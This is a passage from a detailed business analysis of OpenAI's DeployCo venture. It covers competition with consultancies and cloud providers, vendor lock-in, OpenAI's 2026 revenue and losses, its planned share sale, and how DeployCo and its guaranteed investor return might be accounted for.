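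The partnership announcement, carried by 01net, describes Ode as speeding up LogicGate's existing plan for AI agents, so Ode deserves credit more for the faster delivery than for the idea. The 25% reduction is a single unaudited figure and may partly reflect simpler customers or other improvements at LogicGate.

A fee of this size is large for the customers Anthropic had in mind. At $3 million, it would be ten times what the median large American company expected to spend on AI in 2026. If the system saved each doctor half an hour a day, 220 days a year, and an hour was worth $150, a medical group with 200 doctors could recover the fee in about 11 months. A group with 20 doctors would need about nine years.

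Ode seems to have enough demand for now. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said on 22 October that Ode could not keep up with demand, according to TMTPost's *黑石总裁反驳人工智能泡沫论，称需求呈"抛物线式"增长*. Gray had a reason to emphasize demand, since he was arguing that AI was not a bubble and Blackstone owns part of Ode. But his statement is believable because 160 engineers in groups of three can handle only about 53 projects at a time.

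In October Anthropic announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 per person, enough for a course but not for years of practice on difficult projects. The training could still help customers maintain the systems that Ode leaves behind.

Anthropic also planned a separate European consultancy with Hg, according to *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would have offices in London and Berlin and mainly serve companies that sell software to other businesses. Hg already had about 150 AI specialists helping its portfolio companies and expected to keep them. On 3 November, Hg announced funding for what is probably the same venture (*New AI transformation company raises funding to advance AI adoption in Europe*, 2026). OpenAI has put its outside investors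 into one company that it controls, while Anthropic seems willing to share ownership of several.

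## Consulting firms and cloud companies in the same business

Three of DeployCo's investors, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, also compete with it. TechInformed pointed out when DeployCo launched that these firms already sell some of the same hands-on AI work. Axios offered two explanations for their investment. The generous one was that the firms would learn more about OpenAI's technology and plans, and could share that knowledge with clients. The cynical one was that OpenAI had persuaded them to help fund a company that would replace them.

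The generous explanation doesn't fit McKinsey and Capgemini very well. In February 2026, both had joined OpenAI's Frontier Alliances programme, which already promised them "roadmap insight" and access to OpenAI's product and research teams. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Accenture got the same promise, and neither is among DeployCo's known investors. Bain & Company was outside the programme, so it had more to learn, though it had already worked with OpenAI for over three years.

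Bain & Company announced that its private equity clients and their portfolio companies get priority access to joint projects by Bain and DeployCo. With so few engineers available, this access could be worth more to Bain than its shares in DeployCo, because it gives private equity firms a reason to hire Bain.

When McKinsey and Capgemini joined the Frontier Alliances, three months before DeployCo launched, the heads of both firms commented on working with OpenAI. McKinsey's Bob Sternfels said that the firm's expertise and OpenAI's technology would help clients "capture real value". Capgemini's Aiman Ezzat said the partnership put his company "at the cutting edge of what's possible". Both were talking about the alliance, so their statements don't explain why their firms bought shares in DeployCo.

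DeployCo is too small to replace these firms soon. It has hundreds of engineers, while Accenture alone has given ChatGPT to tens of thousands of its staff. But if DeployCo grows large enough to take a lot of their work, their shares in it will make up for little of the lost profit. A consultancy that invested $100 million at the $14 billion valuation would own about 0.7% of DeployCo. If it lost a project worth $2 million in profit to DeployCo, its share of DeployCo's profit on that project would be about $14,000.

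Joint work is therefore the most plausible motive. A consultancy that brings in DeployCo can still charge for planning the project and retraining the client's staff. If it doesn't work with DeployCo, it may lose the client altogether.

### The Frontier Alliances, the Partner Network and IBM

Frontier is OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents that work across a company's software. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) named McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini as the first consultancies to help customers use it. McKinsey and BCG mainly advise managers on where to use agents and how to reorganise the work. Accenture and Capgemini do more of what Fortune (2026) called "the messy business" of connecting Frontier to a company's existing systems. OpenAI's own forward deployed engineers work alongside all four.

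At an insurer, for example, McKinsey might help managers decide which claims an agent should handle and who should review its decisions. Capgemini could then connect the agent to the claims database and set up the procedures for running it.

On 14 June, OpenAI (2026) opened a broader programme, the Partner Network, with $150 million of funding. It has three tiers (Select, Advanced and Elite), and partners rise through them by selling OpenAI's products, gaining technical skills, completing deployments and pursuing customers together with OpenAI's salespeople ("co-selling"). The programme is also open to resellers and independent software developers, according to Channel Dive.

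OpenAI wanted 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. Even if it spent the whole $150 million on their training, that would be only $500 each, compared with $10,000 per person in the training programme Anthropic announced in October. Partners may pay for training too, but the certificate probably shows that a consultant knows OpenAI's products, not that they can build a difficult system.

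OpenAI is also testing a smaller scheme called Forward Deployed Experts, in which selected consultants learn the methods of OpenAI's engineers so they can help with harder projects. This could ease the shortage of engineers more than the 300,000 certificates, because the participants already work with customers.

IBM joined the Partner Network in August. It agreed to set up a dedicated OpenAI practice, certify thousands of consultants and engineers, and add OpenAI's models to the software its consultants use (Greiner, 2026, *IBM partners with OpenAI to drive enterprise AI deployment*). The two companies also plan products for banks, governments, telecoms companies and retailers. Their other joint work includes modernising old software and expanding an existing cybersecurity partnership.

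Mark Tauschek of Info-Tech Research Group told Greiner that the consultancies were "all picking their horses" among the AI suppliers. Several of the largest work with more than one. Accenture works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Capgemini works with OpenAI and Microsoft. This is sensible because their clients don't all use the same supplier, but it means OpenAI can't count on its partners to recommend it.

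### Where a partner and DeployCo could bid for the same job

DeployCo offers most of the same services as OpenAI's partners.

| Part of the job | Outside firms that sell it | What DeployCo offers |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to use AI | McKinsey, BCG, Bain & Company | A short study, followed by a choice of workflows |
| Building the system | McKinsey's QuantumBlack, BCG X, Accenture | Engineers who design, build and test it |
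| Connecting it to existing software and data | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM | The same engineers |
| Changing jobs and training staff | McKinsey, BCG, Accenture | Help with redesigning work, alongside its partners |

OpenAI said that DeployCo would work "closely with and alongside" the alliance partners, but it didn't say who gets a job that both DeployCo and a partner want. That may often depend on the size of the job. If a bank wants the same assistant in 30 countries, it needs hundreds of people who know the local systems and languages, which Accenture can supply and DeployCo can't. If it wants one difficult credit-risk tool that depends on the newest model, a few engineers with access to OpenAI's researchers may be the better choice.

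The worst conflicts are likely on jobs in between, such as a $5 million claims system for one insurer, which Capgemini and DeployCo could both build. Capgemini would have reason to be careful about co-selling, because if it told OpenAI's salespeople about the insurer's plans, DeployCo might hear of them and make its own offer. Capgemini could avoid this by proposing another developer's model, and OpenAI would then lose both the model sale and the building work.

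OpenAI could reduce this risk by promising to keep DeployCo out of any deal a partner brings in. That would be easier for OpenAI to accept than for DeployCo's outside investors, because OpenAI could still sell its model.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Amazon and Microsoft both announced large engineering programmes within a few days in the summer of 2026.

| | DeployCo | Microsoft Frontier Company | AWS Forward Deployed Engineering |
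|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | More than $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Staff | Hundreds of engineers | 6,000 industry and engineering experts | Thousands |
| Legal form | Separate company that OpenAI controls | Unit of Microsoft | Unit of Amazon Web Services |
| What the parent mainly wants to sell | OpenAI's models | Microsoft's cloud and software | Amazon's cloud |

Microsoft promised to place its 6,000 experts with customers to build AI systems and keep improving them. Customers can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or others. Microsoft's engineers helped one early customer, the London Stock Exchange Group, add AI to a product that answers finance professionals' questions. Microsoft described the early results as measurable but didn't publish any measurements.

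Directions on Microsoft (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the programme looked like a reorganisation of Microsoft's consulting service and other existing groups, and that its 6,000 people included salespeople. It was unclear whether the $2.5 billion was new money. That sum is about $417,000 per person. Spread over three years, it would be $139,000 a year, less than many senior engineers earn, so customers' fees or existing budgets would have to cover much of the cost.

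Still, existing staff can start work sooner than people Microsoft has yet to hire. Tauschek thought Microsoft had an early advantage because it could supply thousands of skilled engineers quickly.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its $1 billion organisation on 30 June. Teams of five or six engineers work with a customer in cycles of about 45 days, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon claims that using AI agents cuts projects "from months to days", which is hard to reconcile with a 45-day cycle. The National Football League, one of the first customers, said its products took weeks. Amazon's "days" may refer only to the time spent writing the software.

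Amazon promises that customers will be able to manage alone afterwards. The customer's programmers first watch, then help to build, and finally run the system themselves. Amazon also leaves them documentation and a "knowledge graph", a map of how the company's data fits together that agents can consult. OpenAI has said less about this handover than about any other part of the work.

But the knowledge graph and the agents run in the customer's AWS account, so a customer that no longer needs Amazon's engineers still pays Amazon for computing every month. Amazon can therefore afford to teach customers to be independent, or even to lose money on the engineers. DeployCo can't do this as easily, because its investors need DeployCo itself to become valuable.

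Both cloud companies also use outside consultancies. Microsoft lists Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC as partners. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* describes teams with AWS credentials that Amazon is setting up inside consulting firms. An insurer could therefore get three proposals, one each for OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Amazon's technology, with Accenture named in more than one.

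Microsoft's programme is a bigger threat to DeployCo than to OpenAI, because OpenAI still benefits if Microsoft wins a job and the customer chooses an OpenAI model. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to the newsletter ARPU, so it has an indirect interest in DeployCo's success even though the two compete for customers.

### Whether the AI developers can reach the people in charge

Consultancies have access to boards. Gartner's Arun Chandrasekaran thought the AI developers lacked that access, though OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards. He also doubted that the developers could discuss transforming a business in enough depth, according to Zhao.

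Both claims can be true. A board may invite OpenAI to explain what its models can do, and later ask a consultancy it has known for ten years whether to close a department. OpenAI seems to have thought it needed help with access. Denise Dresser, then its chief revenue officer, said in February that OpenAI had turned to consultancies because of their deep relationships with large companies, TechInformed reported.

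But access to a board doesn't get a system built. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only about a third had begun to expand it across the company. This suggests that persuading the board is easier than carrying out the work. Many large companies had been paying consultants for years by then, but the survey doesn't compare them with companies that hadn't hired any, so it can't show that the consultants' advice failed.

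BBVA's risk team, for example, had approval for its credit tool but lacked technical help, so a consultancy's connections on the board would have added little. By contrast, a company that has to merge two departments before it can use AI needs someone the chief executive trusts to help settle who will run the merged department, as well as engineers to explain what the software needs.

### Advice tilted to one supplier

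A customer that asks DeployCo which model to use should expect it to recommend OpenAI's. Suppose an insurer processes a million documents a month. OpenAI's model costs three cents per document, a competitor's costs one cent, and both are accurate enough. Choosing OpenAI would cost the insurer an extra $240,000 a year, and DeployCo's engineers would have little reason to mention the difference.

Price differences matter more as companies' AI bills grow. Axios's *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) described companies switching to cheaper Chinese models. Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, kept its AI costs flat by using these models.

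Hiring a consultancy doesn't completely solve the problem. The Partner Network rewards sales of OpenAI's products, so a consultancy close to the next tier gains from recommending them. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also own shares in DeployCo. Each firm's stake is likely to be small, so the shares probably influence its advice less than the hope of future work does. Microsoft's engineers can recommend any of several models, but they have a strong reason to recommend Microsoft's cloud.

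The insurer can protect itself by testing several models before it chooses one. The engineers have to collect test cases anyway, and running 300 of them on three models costs little compared with a project that takes months. The insurer's own staff, or a firm with no stake in the result, should compare the answers, because whoever sets the pass mark can favour one supplier.

### The cost of changing supplier

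The cost of leaving depends a lot on how the engineers build the system. The connections to the customer's databases, the access rules and the test cases can mostly stay when the model changes. Instructions tuned to one model may need rewriting. If the agents run on a supplier's own platform, such as Frontier, the customer may have to rebuild them.

Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year for a model and could get an equally good one for $600,000. If switching costs $900,000, the customer needs two and a quarter years to recover the money, and most managers wouldn't bother. If the engineers kept the model separate from everything else, so that switching costs only $200,000, the customer recovers it in six months.

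Such an opportunity could come up often, because AI developers keep overtaking each other. A customer that can't switch has to wait for its supplier to catch up, and has little bargaining power when the supplier raises its price. In the expensive case, a rise of $100,000 a year would annoy the customer but probably not make it leave.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned companies against relying on a single AI developer. He said on CNN that a company without control of its AI "will not remain a firm because you've essentially outsourced your thinking", ARPU reported. That is an exaggeration, since companies have long outsourced important work to lawyers and accountants and survived. Nadella also has a commercial interest in this warning, because Microsoft offers customers a choice of models on its cloud.

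### Karp's warning about customers' knowledge

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made the harshest version of this argument. In a television interview on 1 July, he said that chief executives were privately telling him they got "no value" from the AI tools they paid for. He went further in a letter to shareholders, which The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* dates to 3 August, warning of the danger of "handing the creators of the language models the keys to their institutions".

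Karp's main concern was customers' "alpha", an investor's term for an advantage that competitors lack. He wrote that the AI developers were "structurally designed to capture" it. He argued that they had built their models from the written work of the whole civilisation and now had "their sights set on global industry". *Can Palantir CEO Alexander Karp Overhaul Software Industry's Behavior?* (Evans, 2026) includes the full text. According to Cloud Wars, Karp said on an earnings call that customers were paying AI developers to move the customers' expertise into the models and build competing businesses.

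OpenAI and Anthropic have said that customers' data is secure and that they don't train their models on it, Madhyamam reported, although OpenAI makes an exception for businesses that opt in. If the companies keep these promises, Karp is wrong about the most direct way they could take a customer's knowledge. In his letter, he gave no example of a developer breaking such a promise.

Knowledge can also leave with the engineers. An engineer who spends a year at a bank learns which warning signs its best loan officers look for, and can use that knowledge at another bank without copying any records. OpenAI presents something close to this as an advantage of DeployCo, which is supposed to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take the lessons to more organisations. Sharing a better way to test an agent is harmless, but a bank's method of spotting bad loans may be part of how it makes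 its money.

SiliconANGLE's *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI* (2026) calls the feared result "data communism", in which every company has access to the same intelligence. This would hurt the bank that had the best method but could benefit the other banks and their customers.

Consultancies have always carried lessons from one client to the next, and so has Palantir through its products. The main difference is that an AI developer such as OpenAI could build a method it learned at one bank into a product and sell it to thousands of banks at once, whereas McKinsey advises banks one at a time.

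Karp has a large commercial interest in the warning, because Palantir competes with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as using their technology. He credited the customers' "revolt" for some of Palantir's growth, and its second-quarter revenue rose 93% from a year earlier, to $1.9 billion. That shows strong demand for its software, but customers could have bought it for reasons unrelated to fear of OpenAI. They also become dependent on Palantir, since leaving would mean rebuilding the ontology that holds their data together.

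A defence of Karp in Fortune (2026) turned his warning into questions a customer can ask a supplier: who owns the data, where does the supplier store copies, and does anything go back to the supplier? OpenAI has a partial answer to the second question. According to Parekh, the misuse detection OpenAI previewed in August would keep customers' data on computers the customers control or protect it with encryption keys they hold.

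None of this covers what the engineers remember. A customer needs a contract that lists the methods DeployCo may not reuse, and perhaps also bars the same engineers from working for the customer's closest competitors for a year or two. DeployCo has good reason to resist that bar, because it has only a few hundred engineers and can't keep many of them away from other banks.

Karp recommends that companies instead use open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. The model's developer then doesn't receive their records and cannot withdraw the model. But a company still needs engineers to install the model, and any it hires from outside will also learn how the business works.

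## OpenAI's revenue, losses and planned share sale

When OpenAI launched DeployCo in May 2026, its revenue was growing fast but falling short of its plans. Annualised revenue, often calculated as one month's sales times twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion at the start of 2026, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL. By spring OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, according to PitchBook research summarised in Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Pressure as Its IPO Timeline Slips Further* (2026). Roughly 40% of that came from business customers. Two weeks before the launch, PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses.

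OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and investors valued it at $852 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). But it had also committed to spending about $1.15 trillion on infrastructure, mostly computing, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets*. That was equal to 48 years of revenue at the spring rate. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar Question* gives an older figure of $1.4 trillion over eight years, which may cover different contracts.

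### Revenue and losses through November

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | About $7 billion | $1.22 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| Third | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

The first row comes from Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers*, which gives the loss as a percentage of revenue. The other two come from documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier.

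The "adjusted" loss leaves out some expenses. The main known one is share-based pay, which reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss that Landymore (2026) quotes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Growth then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, while the company described itself as "rapidly growing".

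Even if OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat at $50 billion, it would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because sales were still climbing during the summer. Its revenue for 2026 would be about $35 billion. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI wanted to triple its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. At $35 billion, it would fall roughly $4 billion short.

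The annualised figure is also partly a forecast. Landymore writes that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. An error in the projection could make revenue look flat when it is rising, or rising when it is flat.

OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI projected a total cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 leaves an average of about $58 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. If the $130 billion is all available cash, it would last a little over two years at that rate. OpenAI will therefore probably have to raise more money before DeployCo's investors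 can claim their guaranteed return in 2031.

### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

In September, Axios, Reuters and others reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. Early in October, it emerged that OpenAI's own figure was almost $50 billion, though sales had not fallen. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that OpenAI had given investors the higher number to make comparison with Anthropic easier.

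OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product.

A $20 billion gap is surprisingly large. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to KSL. If OpenAI left out only a cut of that size, the gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI's total revenue. OpenAI must therefore leave out most of what some partners' customers pay. If it recorded only a fifth of those payments, for example, $25 billion of partner sales would explain the gap.

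The same rule could hide part of DeployCo's contribution. If an insurer buys OpenAI's model through a cloud provider to run a system that DeployCo built, much of the money may never appear in OpenAI's revenue.

The $70 billion figure soon appeared again with a different meaning. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

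### Why business customers matter before a share sale

Listed companies publish their results every quarter, and their share price can drop sharply when sales miss the forecast. Sales to businesses are usually easier to forecast than consumer subscriptions. A bank may sign for three years, which lets the supplier tell shareholders how much signed business it has yet to deliver, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber can cancel next month. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and The Decoder reported that the number of users had stalled at around 900 million.

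PitchBook gives "revenue quality" the largest weight, 25%, in the score it uses to compare AI companies. In June it gave OpenAI 4.8 out of 10 overall, Rolfes reported.

By November OpenAI had better news for investors. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that most of its revenue now came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI also said that its annualised business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. If business revenue made up at least half of the $50 billion in September, it grew by at least $12.5 billion in three months. OpenAI's total annualised revenue can't have grown by much more than $23 billion in that time, so businesses supplied most of the growth.

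DeployCo can't have contributed much to this growth. Even the $100 million a year that 200 engineers might bring in would be only 0.2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Kitson names the programming tool Codex, which programmers can start using without anyone visiting their office, as a main cause of the growth. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, also cites aggressive price cuts.

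But sales of this kind are less dependable than a three-year contract. Landymore reports that insiders told the Journal revenue stopped growing in the autumn because customers weren't spending more on OpenAI's products. A programmer who pays by use can quickly try a competitor's model, while a customer with a DeployCo system would find it much harder to switch. If OpenAI had enough DeployCo customers, a badly received model would hurt its sales less.

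### The confidential filing and the valuation

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, review a draft prospectus before investors and competitors see it. OpenAI must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, and had not done so by early December.

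OpenAI's planned share sale has slipped past its target of the fourth quarter of 2026, which PitchBook called unrealistic in April. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She called the sale "another fundraise" and said the money raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility about the timing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly didn't want to list at a valuation below $1 trillion. In November Brockman said OpenAI would be ready in 2027, and Forlini reported in December that this was still the plan.

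Meanwhile, in October OpenAI was seeking to raise another $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*. Rolfes replied in PitchBook's *The Daily Pitch* (2026) that OpenAI was worth closer to $1 trillion. He argued that the company was "priced on a target it hasn't hit", namely the $70 billion of annualised revenue it expected by the end of the year.

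The arithmetic supports him. At 20 times annualised revenue, $70 billion gives a valuation of $1.4 trillion and $50 billion gives $1 trillion. The missing $20 billion of revenue would roughly account for the gap between the two valuations, though PitchBook may have reached its estimate in another way.

The following weeks mostly proved him right. At the end of November OpenAI would have needed to grow by 40% in one month to reach the target. It had already cut the valuation and the amount it was seeking. Investors had supplied a first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, The Straits Times reported, but by December OpenAI was struggling to complete the round, which had been reduced to $20 billion. Still, those first investors paid 25 times annualised revenue, well above PitchBook's estimate.

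Morningstar calculated that OpenAI would have to generate $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) by 2030 to justify even an $852 billion valuation. Based on its first-quarter results, OpenAI was heading for an outflow of $10 billion to $30 billion that year. Morningstar owns PitchBook and used its research, so the two companies' views are not independent. The calculation also predates the jump in third-quarter revenue.

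Anthropic's listing in November gave investors a public company to compare with OpenAI. In the third quarter Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, though its revenue includes the partner sales that OpenAI leaves out. In early December its shares traded 45% above their offer price. This suggests that investors will pay a lot for an AI developer, but it doesn't show that they will accept losses as large as OpenAI's.

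### What a DeployCo project could earn

A customer can pay DeployCo to build a system, then pay OpenAI each time the finished system uses a model.

In an invented example, an insurer pays DeployCo $2 million for a claims system that takes a year to build. The engineers and other direct costs come to $1.4 million. The system then handles two million claims a year for five years, using 50 cents' worth of OpenAI's models on each.

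| Income from the invented project | Customer pays | Gross margin | Left after direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building fee, to DeployCo | $2 million | 30% | $0.6 million |
| Model use, to OpenAI, at its reported margin | $5 million | 33% | $1.65 million |
| The same model use at a software company's margin | $5 million | 80% | $4 million |

A 30% gross margin is typical of consulting, because most of what clients pay goes to the people doing the work. Accenture, for instance, has reported about 32% in recent years. Software companies often keep 70% to 80%, as Palantir now does, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. OpenAI's gross margin was only 33%, according to Sacra, so selling model use has so far earned it about the same margin as consulting.

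OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on computing its models' answers in 2025, about 65% of its revenue, and projected $14.1 billion for 2026. If that projection holds and revenue reaches $35 billion, the share would fall to about 40%, and OpenAI's gross margin could approach 60%. But the projection may be too low given how quickly usage grew that year. OpenAI also has to pay Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030. In April the two companies capped those payments at $38 billion, which will save OpenAI an estimated $70 billion to $97 billion.

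In the example, model use brings in more than the building fee does, but that depends on the price and the number of claims. If the model's price fell by half every year and the insurer's use didn't grow, OpenAI would receive $1.9 million over the five years, slightly less than the fee. With 200,000 claims a year instead of two million, it would receive $500,000 over the five years at the original price. If the insurer would have spent $400,000 a year on OpenAI's models anyway, DeployCo's work added only $600,000 of the $1 million a year.

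The split also gives OpenAI a reason to keep DeployCo's prices low. If DeployCo built the system at cost to win the job, its owners would give up $600,000. OpenAI, with an estimated 71% of the shares, would lose about $430,000 of that but could earn $1.65 million from the model use. The outside investors would lose the rest and get nothing from the models, unless OpenAI gave DeployCo a share of that revenue. The guarantee protects them against this, which may be one reason they wanted it.

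DeployCo is too small to make up OpenAI's sales shortfall before a listing in 2027. With 200 engineers in teams of three, it could finish about 67 systems a year. At $1 million of model use each, they would add $67 million to annual revenue, about half a percent of the $12.5 billion by which OpenAI missed its November expectations. With 4,000 engineers, it could add $1.3 billion every year, and the total could become significant by 2030 if customers kept using the older systems. In a 2027 prospectus, two or three large customers with measured savings would probably help OpenAI more than DeployCo's revenue.

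### Whether DeployCo keeps costs off OpenAI's accounts

Some trade-press articles claim that DeployCo keeps the cost of delivery, mainly engineers' pay, off OpenAI's income statement. Reuters' sources had similarly said before the launch that a separate company could absorb the cost of the engineers.

The claim is almost certainly wrong for the accounts that shareholders will see. US rules normally require a parent to consolidate a company it controls, which means adding all of that company's revenue, expenses, assets and debts to its own. Owning most of the votes is usually enough for control, unless the other owners can block ordinary business decisions, such as the budget or the choice of managers. OpenAI has announced that it controls DeployCo, and nobody has reported such a veto.

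OpenAI might have to consolidate DeployCo even without a majority of the votes. A second test applies to some companies whose outside investors don't bear the normal risks of ownership, and a guaranteed return can bring a company under this test. The parent must then consolidate the company if it directs the company's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains. OpenAI appears to meet both conditions, so the guarantee makes it harder to leave DeployCo out of its accounts.

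If DeployCo had revenue of $100 million and costs of $300 million in a year, OpenAI's consolidated operating loss would grow by the full $200 million, not by 71% of it. OpenAI would exclude payments between the two companies from its consolidated results, so $10 million that DeployCo paid OpenAI for model use would count as neither revenue nor an expense.

Further down the income statement, OpenAI would divide the result between its own shareholders and DeployCo's outside investors. If the investors held ordinary shares, they would bear about $57 million of the $200 million loss, but with a guaranteed return they may bear none of it.

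As a separate company, DeployCo still brings in outside cash for salaries and lets OpenAI report the services business separately. OpenAI could also publish a profit figure that excludes DeployCo if it showed how that figure relates to the official one.

OpenAI can already keep some of the engineers' cost out of its headline loss because its adjusted figure excludes pay in shares. If an engineer earns $485,000, half of it in shares, only about $243,000 counts toward that figure. The exclusion also applies to engineers employed by OpenAI itself.

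### How OpenAI might record the guaranteed return

The accounting for the guarantee depends on terms that nobody has published. These are the usual treatments under US rules:

| Terms of the guarantee | Where the investors' stake appears | Where its yearly growth appears |
|---|---|---|
| The investors must be paid out on a fixed date | As a debt | As interest expense |
| The investors may choose to be paid out | Between debt and shareholders' equity | As a deduction from the profit left for ordinary shareholders |
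| OpenAI separately promises to make up any shortfall | The stake as an outside interest in DeployCo, and the promise as a liability at its estimated value | As a gain or loss when the estimate changes |

Axios reported that investors could leave after five years. That sounds more like a choice than a fixed date, which suggests that the second row applies. The third row could also apply if OpenAI made the promise in a separate contract.

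In the first or second case, the guaranteed return would cost OpenAI's shareholders about $700 million in the first year. With the $200 million operating loss in the example, they would bear about $900 million, far more than DeployCo itself lost. The extra charge is small for OpenAI, at about $175 million a quarter, or less than 2% of its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

An operating loss normally excludes interest and payments to outside investors, so the $10.9 billion figure would include the engineers' cash salaries but probably not the guaranteed return. The trade-press claim is roughly backwards, because the cost of raising the $4 billion is more likely than the salaries to be left out of OpenAI's headline loss.
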